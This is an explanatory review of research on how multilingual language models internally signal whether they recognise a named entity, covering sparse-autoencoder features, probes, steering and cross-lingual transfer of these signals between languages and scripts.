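# Entity familiarity signals across languages and scripts in multilingual language models

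## How a model tells names it knows from names it does not

During training, language models learn facts about entities (named people, places, works and organisations), but they learn far more about some than about others. Researchers have found internal states that differ between the names a model can recall facts about and the names it cannot. Any such state is a familiarity signal. These signals matter because a model that lacks the facts to answer a question can either abstain, declining to answer for lack of knowledge, or hallucinate, giving a fluent answer that is false or unsupported.

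Most of the evidence comes from English prompts. An English prompt about the basketball player Michael Jordan spells his name in Latin letters, while a Hindi prompt will probably use the Devanagari spelling, माइकल जॉर्डन. The two spellings share no characters, so the model receives quite different strings of tokens and may not recognise both as a name it knows.

There are three views of how familiarity signals work across languages. On the shared-signal view, one signal serves every language and script. On the language-specific view, Hindi has its own signal, separate from the English one. On the failed-trigger view, the signal is shared, but a name in another script often fails to activate it, so the model treats a famous person as unknown. Most of the tools for testing these views come from two studies of English prompts, one on Google's Gemma 2 models and one on Anthropic's Claude 3.5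 Haiku.

### Reading and changing a model's internal state

A language model keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, which each layer in turn reads from and adds to. Attention heads within the layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. In "Michael Jordan", for example, once the model has processed "Jordan", the vector at that token also carries information about "Michael". The last token of a name is therefore a sensible place to look for a familiarity signal.

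The vector is a long list of numbers, and the individual numbers rarely mean much. Interpretability researchers mostly work on the hypothesis that meanings correspond to directions in the space of such vectors. A direction that stands for something interpretable is a feature. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rewrite the residual stream as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

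$$x \approx a_1(x)\,d_1 + a_2(x)\,d_2 + \dots + b$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream at one token, each $d_j$ is a direction in the dictionary, $a_j(x)$ is that direction's strength in $x$, and $b$ is a constant. The SAE is trained to reconstruct $x$ accurately while keeping nearly all of the strengths at zero. Each feature it finds is called a latent, and a latent fires on a token when its strength there is above zero. Training does not specify what each latent should stand for, so researchers work that out afterwards from the text on which it fires.

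A probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples, such as a few thousand names marked known or unknown, to predict the label from the model's internal state. Probes take little compute to train and are often accurate, but they will use anything that helps predict the label, including information that the model itself never uses.

Researchers have to change a model's internal states to find out which ones it uses. In steering, they add a feature's direction to the residual stream, $x \leftarrow x + \alpha d_j$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and check whether the model's behaviour changes. In activation patching, they copy an internal state from one run of the model into another. If copying a state from a run on a known name into a run on an unknown name shifts the output towards the known name's answer, that state carries something the answer depends on.

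### The known-entity and unknown-entity features in Gemma 2

The idea of a general familiarity signal, one that works for films as well as athletes, goes back to *Do I Know This Entity?* by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They took the names of 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, an open database, along with attributes such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They then prompted two Gemma 2 models, with roughly 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, to complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by".

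Ferrando and colleagues counted a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the names in between. The labels are rough, as they acknowledge, because a model can guess an attribute of someone it knows nothing about, or know a person well but get the listed attributes wrong. This hardly matters for their purpose, but it will matter a good deal when comparing languages, because the labels reflect how well the model answers English prompts.

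The next step was to find latents that fire on one group of names and stay silent on the other. For each latent $j$, they computed a separation score:

$$s_j^{\text{known}} = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

The two terms on the right are the shares of known and unknown names for which the latent fires on the last token. A hypothetical latent that fired on 80% of known names and 5% of unknown names would score 0.75. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for detecting unknown names.

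A high score on films alone might only mean that a latent responds to Hollywood, so the researchers ranked latents by their lowest score across the four entity types. They excluded any latent that fired on more than 2% of random tokens from a large text collection, then selected the top known-entity latent and the top unknown-entity latent for each model. Separation scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off, while the most general latents were in the middle of the network. In the smaller Gemma model, the two selected latents are in layers 13 and 15.

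The selected latents seem to track familiarity in general. The known-entity feature fires on Michael Jordan and the film *12 Angry Men*, while the unknown-entity feature fires on "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent *20 Angry Men*. The misspelling is the paper's most suggestive example for questions about scripts, because one extra letter was enough to make a very famous name register as unknown. The parallel with transliteration (writing a name from one script in the letters of another) is loose, though, because माइकल जॉर्डन is the ordinary Hindi spelling and has presumably appeared in training text many times, whereas "Joordan" is a typo.

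They also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity feature fired on 53% of the titles in the smaller Gemma, 55% in the larger one and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model which they also analyzed. The known-entity feature fired on 6%, 22% and 13.4%, respectively. Some titles may overlap with older text, so these are not pure error rates. But they show that even in English, the unknown-entity feature fails to fire on many unfamiliar names.

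Ferrando and colleagues compared latent activity with token probability on a large sample of web text and found correlations between roughly 0 and 0.07. This is good evidence that the latents were not simply responding to how predictable that text was. They might have been, because well-known names consist of predictable tokens ("Angry" makes "Men" likely). Latents that only tracked predictability would be useless for comparing languages, since text in a low-resource language, one with little text in the training data, is less predictable to a model overall. The result may not carry over to Hindi or Amharic, so the check would have to be run again for those languages.

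The paper became influential because of its steering experiments. The SAEs came from the base model, which had no chat training, whereas models learn to abstain during chat training. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma a sample of 100 questions about unknown names, adding one latent's direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's instruction. Adding the unknown-entity latent made the model abstain on almost every question, for all four types of entity. The known-entity latent lowered abstention only slightly, though it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. They used ten randomly chosen latents at the same strength as a control. When they edited the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction, abstention dropped sharply. The effects were similar but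 weaker in the larger Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-entity latent did not reduce abstention at all.

The features also affect the attention heads that the model uses to recall facts about a name. Activation patching showed that recall happens in two stages, as earlier work had found in other models. Early attention heads gather the whole name into its last token. Later heads attend to that token, extract attributes from it (such as "NBA" and "Clippers" for the player Kawhi Leonard) and carry them to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. These later heads pay more attention to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention, even for known names, and steering with the known-entity feature increased it. The reduction was less consistent in the larger Gemma model, where the top unknown-entity feature lowered attention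 significantly more than a random latent did in only 1 of 10 comparisons, compared with 9 of 10 in the smaller model.

If this is right, a familiarity signal may affect both whether the model can recall the facts and whether it attempts an answer. Writing a famous name in a script where the model doesn't recognize it could then make both less likely. This is speculation, because every prompt that Ferrando and colleagues print is in English, with every name in Latin letters.

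The steering experiments used very large values of $\alpha$, between 400 and 550, or about twice the length of the residual stream vector. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, audited the same two latents in the chat version of the smaller Gemma. They reproduced both the separation of known from unknown names and the strong effect of steering. But when they set the unknown-entity feature only to values it takes on ordinary inputs, abstention barely changed.

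Their main test works on pairs of questions, one about a known name and one about an unknown name. Copy the feature's value from the unknown-name question into the known-name question, and measure how much of the natural gap in abstention appears:

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{\text{abstention after copying} - \text{abstention before}}{\text{natural gap in abstention}}$$

A value of 1 would mean that the feature accounts for the whole gap. Both published latents moved only a small fraction of the gap. The test can detect an effect, since a separate refusal direction, included as a control, did show one at natural values.

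Che and Li also considered that the SAE might have picked out the wrong direction, so they tried the difference between the average state on known names and the average state on unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, installing that direction's natural values affected abstention strongly, while removing them affected it weakly. Gemma showed the reverse. Familiarity is therefore probably spread over more than one direction in these models, and perhaps not in the same way in each.

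This criticism applies less to the weight-editing result, because the edit removes a direction instead of amplifying it. But the edit removes it at every token and in every layer, so it is an imprecise test of what one signal does at the end of a name.

In the same audit, Che and Li tested entities that have both a common name and a rare alias. The model answered more accurately under the common name. Copying the known-entity feature's value from the common-name prompt into the alias prompt did not restore the accuracy. If a transliterated name behaves like a rare alias, then switching on the familiarity signal by hand will not restore accuracy for it either, because something earlier in the model's computation is missing.

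### Abstention as the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025 Anthropic published a second account of the same behaviour, in a production model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a dictionary of 30 million features, closely related to the SAE, that stands in for part of the computation in each layer. With it they drew attribution graphs, which map the features that contributed to a particular output and the connections between them.

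One example uses the invented-sounding name Michael Batkin. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with pickleball. This is reasonable for a text predictor, since some sport has to come next. If a user asks the assistant which sport Batkin plays, it responds with an apology and a statement that it can find no record of him. Chat training has evidently added a mechanism that blocks the guess.

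In the graph for the apology, features for sport push towards the name of a sport, but a group that Lindsey and colleagues label "can't answer" outweighs them. Surprisingly, the "can't answer" features are switched on by features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant. A group of unfamiliar-name features adds to the push, and these too seem to be on by default whenever a name appears. Claude therefore starts out inclined to abstain, rather than abstaining only after it detects that it doesn't know the answer, and it answers only if something suppresses that inclination.

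When Claude is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features specific to Jordan activate a group of known-entity and "known answer" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". When Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated the "known answer" features in the same prompt about Michael Batkin, a made-up person, Claude named a sport apparently at random, such as chess. Inhibiting those features in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words like "Underspecified".

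The arrangement also suggests how some hallucinations arise. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. Several known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Recognising the name suppressed the default of abstaining, so Claude named a paper without knowing one of his. When the researchers inhibited the features strongly enough, Claude abstained. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes such cases as misfires.

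Both studies find that known and unknown names activate different features and that those features influence abstention, but they differ on which features have the stronger effect. In Gemma, the unknown-entity feature had a strong effect and the known-entity feature a weak one. In Claude, the known-entity features had a strong effect, and activating the unfamiliar-name features in the Jordan prompt was not enough to make the model abstain. The studies used different models, feature dictionaries and intervention strengths, so the contrast may not be fundamental. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their interventions had to be very strong compared with the features' natural activity, that they have probably found only part of the mechanism, and that their method gives a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

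The default suggests what should happen when Claude fails to recognise a name in another script. If माइकल जॉर्डन (Michael Jordan) does not activate the known-entity features, nothing suppresses the "can't answer" group, and Claude should apologise instead of inventing a career. But this assumes that the default is as strong in a Hindi conversation as in an English one. The study's entity prompts are in English, so it offers no evidence either way, although the same publication finds features common to English, French and Chinese in an antonym task.

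### Discrimination and threshold

In the Karpathy case, the known-entity features were only weakly active, but that was enough for the model to answer. It therefore helps to treat the familiarity signal as a score and to consider discrimination and threshold separately. Discrimination is how well the score ranks known names above unknown ones, regardless of the cut-off. The threshold is the cut-off above which the model answers.

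Suppose that in one language known names score 2 on average and unknown names score 0. Both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the model answers whenever the score is above 1. It will then answer questions about 84% of known names and 16% of unknown ones. If the scores shift when the same questions are asked in a second language, but the threshold stays at 1, these percentages will change.

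| Case | Known names answered | Unknown names answered | Chance that a known name outscores an unknown one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First language | 84% | 16% | 92% |
| Second language, every score lower by 1 | 50% | 2% | 92% |
| Second language, every score higher by 1 | 98% | 50% | 92% |
| Second language, only the known names' scores lower by 1 | 50% | 16% | 76% |

When every score falls by 1, the model answers fewer questions about both known and unknown names, and when every score rises by 1, it answers more of both. In both cases the ranking of names is the same as in the first language. The model becomes worse at telling known names from unknown ones only in the last row, where the scores of known names fall and those of unknown names do not. Under the failed-trigger view, a change of script should have roughly this effect. The share of questions about known names that the model answers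 is 50% in both the second row and the last, so that figure alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, has a formula for each quantity. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply them to language models. Let $H$ be the share of known names answered, $F$ the share of unknown names answered, and $z$ the function that turns a share into the matching position on a standard bell curve. Then

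$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(z(H) + z(F)\right)$$

Discrimination, $d'$, measures how well the scores separate the two groups, and $c$ is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. In the example, $d'$ is 2 in the first three rows and 1 in the last. $c$ is 0 in the first language, 1 when every score falls, and −1 when every score rises.

Lowering every score by 1 has the same effect on the answers as raising the threshold by 1. The formulas recover only the threshold's position relative to the scores, so they cannot show which of the two moved. Finding that out requires reading the scores inside the model.

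A language model's threshold for acting can change separately from its discrimination, the ability to tell when action is warranted. On a benchmark where a model must decide whether a request calls for an external tool, Dong and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini reached nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, although Gemma rarely called the tool and Phi called it most of the time. In their own test of whether an action is warranted, steering shifted the threshold without a significant change in discrimination. These experiments did not test name recognition, so they don't establish that the two quantities also move separately there.

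The wording of the prompt can also move the threshold. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts came from an AI, after a prompt said that either 20% or 80% of them did. In many comparisons, a model gave nearly the same answer to every text, which left little to measure. In the 14 comparisons without this problem, the threshold moved reliably every time, but discrimination changed reliably in only 3. A Hindi question is also a different prompt from its English translation, so models could well abstain at different rates in the two languages even if they represent names the same way in both. This experiment did not vary the language, however.

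Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma a yes-or-no question about whether it was sure that it knew a given entity, and it leaned towards yes even for unknown names. Its latents separated known from unknown names well, so the error came at least partly from the cut-off between yes and no.

Where researchers read the score also matters. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), abstention rose as the instructions required more confidence. But the model's confidence while it was deciding whether to abstain predicted the outcome almost by itself, and the instructed threshold added little. The paper interprets this to mean that the late reading already reflected the decision. A familiarity score read at the last token of the name comes earlier, so it is less likely to reflect the threshold.

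### What "the same signal" could mean in two languages

Two languages can share a signal in three senses. The same feature may fire on known names in both, a probe trained on one language may work in the other, or steering with one feature may have the same effect on abstention in both. These claims are easy to confuse, and the three views make different predictions about them. The table uses English and Hindi as an example.

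| Test | Shared-signal view | Language-specific view | Failed-trigger view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the English known-entity feature fire on known names in Hindi? | Yes, about as often as in English | No, and a different feature does | Yes for names in Latin letters, often not for the same names in Devanagari |
| Does a probe that learned from English work in Hindi? | Yes, nearly as well as one that learned from Hindi | No, though one that learned from Hindi does | Only for the names that the model recognises in Devanagari; it scores the rest as unknown |
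| Does steering with an English feature change abstention in Hindi? | Yes, about as much as in English | Little or not at all, though a Hindi feature does | Yes, about as much as in English |

Steering cannot separate the shared-signal view from the failed-trigger view, because it sets the signal directly and so bypasses the step at which a name's script might fail to trigger it. Steering can provide evidence about the language-specific view, but Che and Li's audit suggests caution there too. Setting a feature far outside its natural range can activate pathways that the model does not ordinarily use, and if this happens in English, it can also happen in Hindi. A convincing steering experiment would use values that the feature takes on real Hindi questions.

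The firing test can also make a shared familiarity signal look language-specific. SAEs divide the model's internal state somewhat arbitrarily, and Che and Li cite work showing that retraining the same SAE from a different random start can produce different latents. An SAE might therefore give Hindi names their own latent even though the model represents familiarity in much the same direction for English and Hindi. If one English latent doesn't fire on Hindi names, that is weak evidence for the language-specific view. The evidence would be considerably stronger if a probe also failed to transfer between the two languages.

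Evaluating a probe requires distinguishing how well its scores separate known names from unknown ones (discrimination) from where the cut-off is set (threshold). If every Hindi name scores 1 lower than its English counterpart, a probe that uses the English cut-off will label half the known Hindi names unknown and have low accuracy, even though it ranks the Hindi names as well as the English ones. Researchers who report only accuracy could therefore mistake a shared signal for a language-specific one.

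The labels are the subtlest problem. A model may know a great deal about Michael Jordan in English but not recognise माइकल जॉर्डन. A researcher who follows the Gemma recipe in Hindi will ask Hindi questions, see the model fail them and label the name unknown. The known-entity feature will not activate on the name, which agrees with the label, so the Hindi separation score will look excellent and seem to support a signal that works equally well in every language. A researcher who carries the labels over from English will count the name as known, see that the feature does not activate and report a failure. Both measure the feature correctly, but they reach different conclusions because they use different labels. To distinguish the failed-trigger view from the shared-signal view, a study needs labels from both languages. It also needs to vary the script of the name separately from the language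 of the question, for instance by putting "Michael Jordan" in Latin letters into an otherwise Hindi sentence.

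## The case for one signal shared by all languages

The shared-signal view builds on a general account of how multilingual models work. In this account, a model processes the tokens of a particular language in its early layers, has largely converted them into concepts common to many languages by the middle layers, and converts the result into words of the output language in the last layers. The familiarity signal seems to belong in the middle layers. Ferrando and colleagues found the most general familiarity latents there, and in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features specific to Michael Jordan activate the known-entity features. If a Hindi question activates those same Jordan features, it should activate the same known-entity features. A model would gain little by learning a second set for Hindi.

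There is good evidence that middle layers represent many concepts in a form shared across languages. Far fewer experiments have tested whether familiarity is one of them.

### Concepts common to many languages

Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three languages. Together they activated features for largeness, and the model answered in the language of the question. To test this account, the researchers replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, and the model produced a synonym in the language of each question. This required setting the synonym features to roughly four times their natural strength in every language.

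They also compared the features active on paragraphs about many topics with those active on their translations, and found the most overlap in the middle layers. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, and the increase was especially clear for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, which have no common alphabet. English still had an advantage, because the shared features for largeness connected more directly to the English words for it than to the French or Chinese ones. A model can therefore share a concept across languages and still produce the English word for it more readily.

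An antonym task might be unusually easy for languages to share. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied grammar in 23 languages using two models with about 8 billion parameters each. Llama 3's training text was over 90% English, while Aya 23 was built to support all 23 languages. For each grammatical concept in each language, such as gender in French, they trained a probe on the model's middle layer. They estimated which SAE latents most influenced the probe's output and kept the top 32. For the same concept in different languages, these sets overlapped by up to 50%. One latent was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it.

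Two probes could share latents without depending on them, so Brinkmann and colleagues also removed latents and measured how much probe accuracy fell. Removing every latent that mattered in at least two languages cut the average accuracy of the Llama 3 probes to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter cut it to 64%, so a small core of latents accounted for most of the drop. However, the SAEs were trained mostly on English text and may have few latents for features specific to Turkish or Hebrew. Brinkmann and colleagues checked that the SAEs also reconstruct other languages well, which reduces this concern.

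Perhaps the common concepts are really English ones, and a model without so much English in its training would not develop them. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with the share of English ranging from 90% down to 20%. They also trained one model on the other four languages alone. For each feature $f$, they measured how evenly its activity was spread over the languages:

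$$H(f) = -\sum_{l} p_l(f)\,\log p_l(f)$$

Here $p_l(f)$ is the share of the feature's active sequences that are in language $l$. The rescaled score runs from 0, for a feature that fires in only one language, to 1, for a feature that fires equally in all of them. With five languages, a feature that fires equally in two and never in the other three scores about 0.43.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the output. This happened at every share of English in the training data, including in the model trained without any. The 4-layer models had similar scores in all layers, so the pattern seems to need a certain depth. Arabic was a partial exception. The tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, and the first few layers used much of their capacity to recombine them, which left less for other processing.

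Researchers still disagree about which language the middle layers most resemble. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compared two kinds of probe on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that they gave different answers. The paper could not determine which kind was right, if either was, because nobody can observe a model's internal language directly. This undermines confident claims that models think in English. But the shared-signal view only requires Hindi and English questions to produce the same internal state, whichever language that state resembles.

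### One language in two scripts

None of these experiments separates the effect of script from the effect of language. French differs from Chinese in both. Serbian allows a cleaner test, because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without loss. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, took 300 sentences and ran them through Google's Gemma 3 27B in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. At the last token of each sentence, Karne recorded the set $F(s)$ of latents that fired. The overlap between two sentences is the number of latents that fired on both, divided by the number that fired on at least one:

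$$J(s, s') = \frac{|F(s) \cap F(s')|}{|F(s) \cup F(s')|}$$

| Sentences compared | What differs | Average overlap over all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic, the same in Latin | Script | 0.73 |
| English, an English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian in Cyrillic, the same in Russian | Language | 0.50 |
| English, a Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English, an unrelated Russian sentence | Script, language, wording and meaning | 0.13 |

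These SAEs have roughly 10 to 20 latents active at a time. If 15 latents fire on each of two sentences, an overlap of 0.73 means they share about 13, and an overlap of 0.13 means they share three or four. The overlap between English and the Russian paraphrase peaked at 0.57, or about 11 of 15, in the lower-middle layers. Changing the script of a Serbian sentence made less difference than rewording an English one, which is about as favorable to the shared-signal view as a result could be.

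Individual latents were less reliable than the totals suggest. Karne selected latents that fired on both the English sentence and the Russian paraphrase and had automatically written labels describing a topic. At layer 53 of 62, these latents failed to fire on 7.3% of English paraphrases, 25.6% of the sentences in Serbian Latin and 34.6% of those in Serbian Cyrillic. One latent labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about the Polish skier Maciej Krezel in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. Choosing latents that fired in English and Russian was bound to make Serbian do somewhat worse, but it does not explain the difference between Serbian's two scripts.

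However, the difference between the scripts was small in the layers where familiarity latents tend to be. At layer 31, halfway through the network, the failure rates were 20.4% for Latin and 22.6% for Cyrillic, and at layer 16 there was almost no difference. If a known-entity latent behaves like these topic latents, changing the script should rarely stop it from activating. But the comparison favors the case for a shared signal. By the end of a sentence about a skier, a model can work out the topic from many other words, while at the end of an unfamiliar-looking name it may have only the name. Both Serbian scripts are also in everyday use, whereas many names rarely appear in any script but their own.

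### Probing for the limits of a model's knowledge

The research so far concerns features for antonyms, grammar and topics. Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, came closer to familiarity by asking whether a model represents the limits of its knowledge in the same way in different languages. They built three datasets:

- FreshQAParallel pairs questions that have a true premise with questions that have a false one. Annotators reversed the premise of each original question, turning "When did Google release ChatGPT?", for example, into "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?" The dataset covers English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Khmer and Lao.
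- SeaRefuse mixes answerable questions with questions about people, places, organisations, events and works that do not exist, in English, Chinese, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese.
- TrueFalseMultiLang consists of true and false statements on six topics, in English, Indonesian, Thai and five other European languages.

For the first and third datasets, GPT-4o translated the English text and linguists checked the result. The main experiments used FreshQAParallel and two models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each layer and language, Xiao and colleagues trained a separate linear probe to distinguish true premises from false ones, using the model's internal state at the last token of each question. They tested every probe on all eight languages without further training. This gives 64 accuracies per layer, eight from testing probes on their own language and 56 from testing them on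 another.

Transfer was poor in the early layers, best in the middle layers of Llama and slightly later in Qwen, and worse again near the output. Harrasse and colleagues found the same rise and fall. In Qwen 7B, transfer was worst at layer 3 and best at layer 19. But even at layer 19, the English probe's accuracy dropped from 89% on English questions to 79% on Khmer ones, and probes from every other language also did worst on Khmer.

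Probes trained on Khmer lost less accuracy when applied to other languages. Xiao and colleagues conclude that whatever separates true from false premises in Khmer is also present in the model's English states, while English has further cues that Khmer lacks. This is plausible, but probes for low-resource languages were also less accurate on their own language and so had less accuracy to lose, which may explain part of the asymmetry.

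### Moving one language onto another

An English probe could fail on Khmer for two quite different reasons. The two languages might encode the distinction along different directions, or they might use the same direction but occupy different regions of the model's internal space, so that the English cut-off is in the wrong place. Xiao and colleagues tried to correct for the second possibility by mean shifting. They averaged the internal states of the training questions in each language and added the difference to every test question in the target language:

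$$\Delta\mu = \mu_{\text{source}} - \mu_{\text{target}}, \qquad x' = x + \Delta\mu$$

The source is the language the probe learned from. Suppose, for illustration, that internal states have two dimensions. In English, known names average (3, 1) and unknown names average (1, 1), and the English probe labels a name "known" whenever the first number is above 2. In Hindi, known names average (1.5, 4) and unknown names average (−0.5, 4). The probe labels both Hindi groups unknown, so it is right half the time if the groups are the same size.

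The overall means are (2, 1) for English and (0.5, 4) for Hindi, so $\Delta\mu$ is (1.5, −3). Adding it moves the known Hindi names to (3, 1) and the unknown ones to (1, 1), where the English probe classifies both groups correctly. The known Hindi names already scored 2 higher than the unknown ones before the shift, and that difference stays the same.

This is true of any linear probe, whatever the number of dimensions. If the probe's score is $w \cdot x + b$, then after the shift it is

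$$w \cdot (x + \Delta\mu) + b = (w \cdot x + b) + w \cdot \Delta\mu$$

Mean shifting adds the same constant, $w \cdot \Delta\mu$, to the probe's score for every question in the target language. This cannot change how well the probe ranks questions within that language (its discrimination), so any gain in accuracy must come from a better-placed threshold.

The gains were large where ordinary transfer was worst. In a comparison of English, Thai and Chinese, Xiao and colleagues computed the means in two ways, from translations of the same questions and from unrelated questions in each language:

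| Layer | Accuracy without a shift | Shift from translated questions | Shift from unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53.1% | 75.6% | 72.0% |
| 5 | 66.3% | 78.9% | 77.9% |
| 17 | 85.3% | 86.5% | 86.0% |
| 18 | 86.0% | 86.5% | 86.6% |

At layer 4, the probes appeared almost useless outside their own language because the cut-off was misplaced, even though most of the information was present. By layers 17 and 18, the shift in the cut-off hardly mattered, and a probe trained on one language worked in another without adjustment. The results at those two layers are the paper's best evidence for a shared signal.

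Mean shifting would be riskier with names than with premises. A false premise is false in every language, so a set of translated questions has the same proportion of false ones in each, but a model may know a name in one language and not in another. In the example above, suppose the model knows 80% of a list of names in English but only 20% of the same list in Hindi. On the first dimension, the English mean is now 2.6 and the Hindi mean is −0.1, so the shift adds 2.7 to the Hindi values and moves unknown Hindi names to 2.2. The shift would remove a real difference between the languages, and the English probe would label every unknown Hindi name as known.

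Their other method, linear projection, can rotate and stretch the target language's states as well as move them. It uses a matrix $W$ that best converts the target-language training questions into their source-language translations:

$$W = \arg\min_{W} \lVert X_{\text{source}} - X_{\text{target}}\,W \rVert_F^2, \qquad x' = x\,W$$

Each row of $X$ is the internal state for one question. There are far fewer questions than dimensions, so many matrices fit the training questions perfectly, and Xiao and colleagues use the smallest. In effect, this matrix treats the state for a new Khmer question as a weighted sum of the states for the Khmer training questions, then applies the same weights to the states for their English translations. After this conversion, probes were nearly as accurate on other languages as on the language they were trained on. In Qwen2.5 14B, a probe trained on Chinese classified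 converted Thai questions with 88.3% accuracy, better than probes trained on Thai did.

A successful projection is useful for anyone who wants to build a detector for Thai, but it is weaker evidence that Thai and Chinese share a signal. Imagine that a model represented known English names at (1, 0) and unknown ones at (−1, 0), but known Hindi names at (0, 1) and unknown ones at (0, −1). These signals are language-specific and at right angles to each other. The English probe would score every Hindi name 0, and mean shifting would change nothing because both languages' means are already zero. A fitted matrix would turn (0, 1) into (1, 0), and transfer would be perfect. A successful projection therefore shows that two signals can be aligned, which may be true even when they are different directions in the model.

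Xiao and colleagues also found that when they converted other languages' states to resemble Khmer ones, the Khmer probe did better on those languages than on Khmer itself. They suggest that the conversion removes irrelevant detail. English states needed 116 dimensions to account for 95% of their variation before the conversion and only 87 after it. A simpler explanation may be that the model separates true from false premises more cleanly in English, and that the conversion preserves this separation. On this reading, the Khmer probe's direction was good, and its errors on Khmer came from questions that the model had not represented well. That would fit the failed-trigger view at least as well as the shared-signal view.

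In a final experiment, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the models to translate questions between pairs of languages, without showing them any answers. After training on Khmer-to-English translation, probe accuracy for Qwen 7B rose by an average of 2.3 points in the best layer, to 88%. For Llama, training on Khmer-to-Thai or Lao-to-English pairs raised accuracy by more than 10 points in the upper layers, including for languages outside the training pair. Accuracy on Chinese improved notably in the Qwen models trained on Khmer and English. Xiao and colleagues compare this to a self-defence reflex, in which unanswerable questions in a weak language activate safeguards in a strong one. They do not test that explanation, and better general alignment between languages would account for most of the pattern.

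### From false premises to unfamiliar names

This evidence all concerns false premises, which are different from unfamiliar names. A model asked when Google released ChatGPT knows both Google and ChatGPT, so the known-entity feature should fire on both, as it would if the question had named OpenAI. The probe must be detecting something else, perhaps that the two names don't belong together. This signal could transfer between languages even if familiarity did not, or the other way round.

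SeaRefuse is the relevant dataset because its unanswerable questions are about entities that do not exist. Xiao and colleagues say it shows the same language-neutral pattern, and they base this on a plot. They pooled more than 120,000 questions from all five languages and used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions along which labelled groups differ most, to look for an axis separating real entities from invented ones. The two groups are separated along that axis in every language.

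The same result could occur without a shared signal. If the model marked familiarity along one direction in English and another in Thai, the sum of the two directions would separate known from unknown names in both languages, and an analysis of questions pooled across languages could well find that sum. To rule this out, a researcher would have to fit the axis on some languages and test it on the rest.

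In the appendix, the accuracy of SeaRefuse probes before any fine-tuning ranges from 93% for Thai to 97% for English. Language-specific signals would also produce such high accuracy, since each probe was tested in the language it was trained on. The paper does not report how accurate a SeaRefuse probe trained in one language is in another, which would be more informative about names than the entire false-premise experiment.

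What the probes detect is also somewhat uncertain. GPT-4o invented all the fictional entities, while the answerable questions come from existing collections and name real ones, so a probe might partly learn what GPT-4o's inventions look like. Nonexistence is also narrower than unfamiliarity, because many real people are unknown to a model. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) addresses this second concern in the Polish Bielik models. Its detector gave similar scores to invented athletes and to real but obscure ones, and it transferred between athletes, cities, writers and musicians. In those models, the signal reflects familiarity and not simply existence.

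*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) provides the most direct test across languages. Brzezinka trained probes to separate real entities from fabricated ones, then changed the wording of the questions from Polish to English and left the names as they were. In the two model families tested, the probes' AUROC (the chance that a real name outscores a fabricated one) in English was 96% to 101% of its value in Polish. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a misplaced cut-off cannot distort this result.

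The result is good evidence that a familiarity signal survives a change in the language of the question. But the name was spelled the same way each time, and Polish and English both use the Latin alphabet. The result is therefore compatible with all three views, even the language-specific one, because the signal could depend on the language of the name, which did not vary.

Brzezinka also found that the probes separated real from fabricated names in every model family, but in Gemma 4 and Qwen3 their scores barely tracked an entity's popularity, with rank correlations of at most 0.11. In two families that developers had adapted to Polish, the average correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.57. The signal may therefore reflect how familiar a name is to a model only after enough training in the relevant language.

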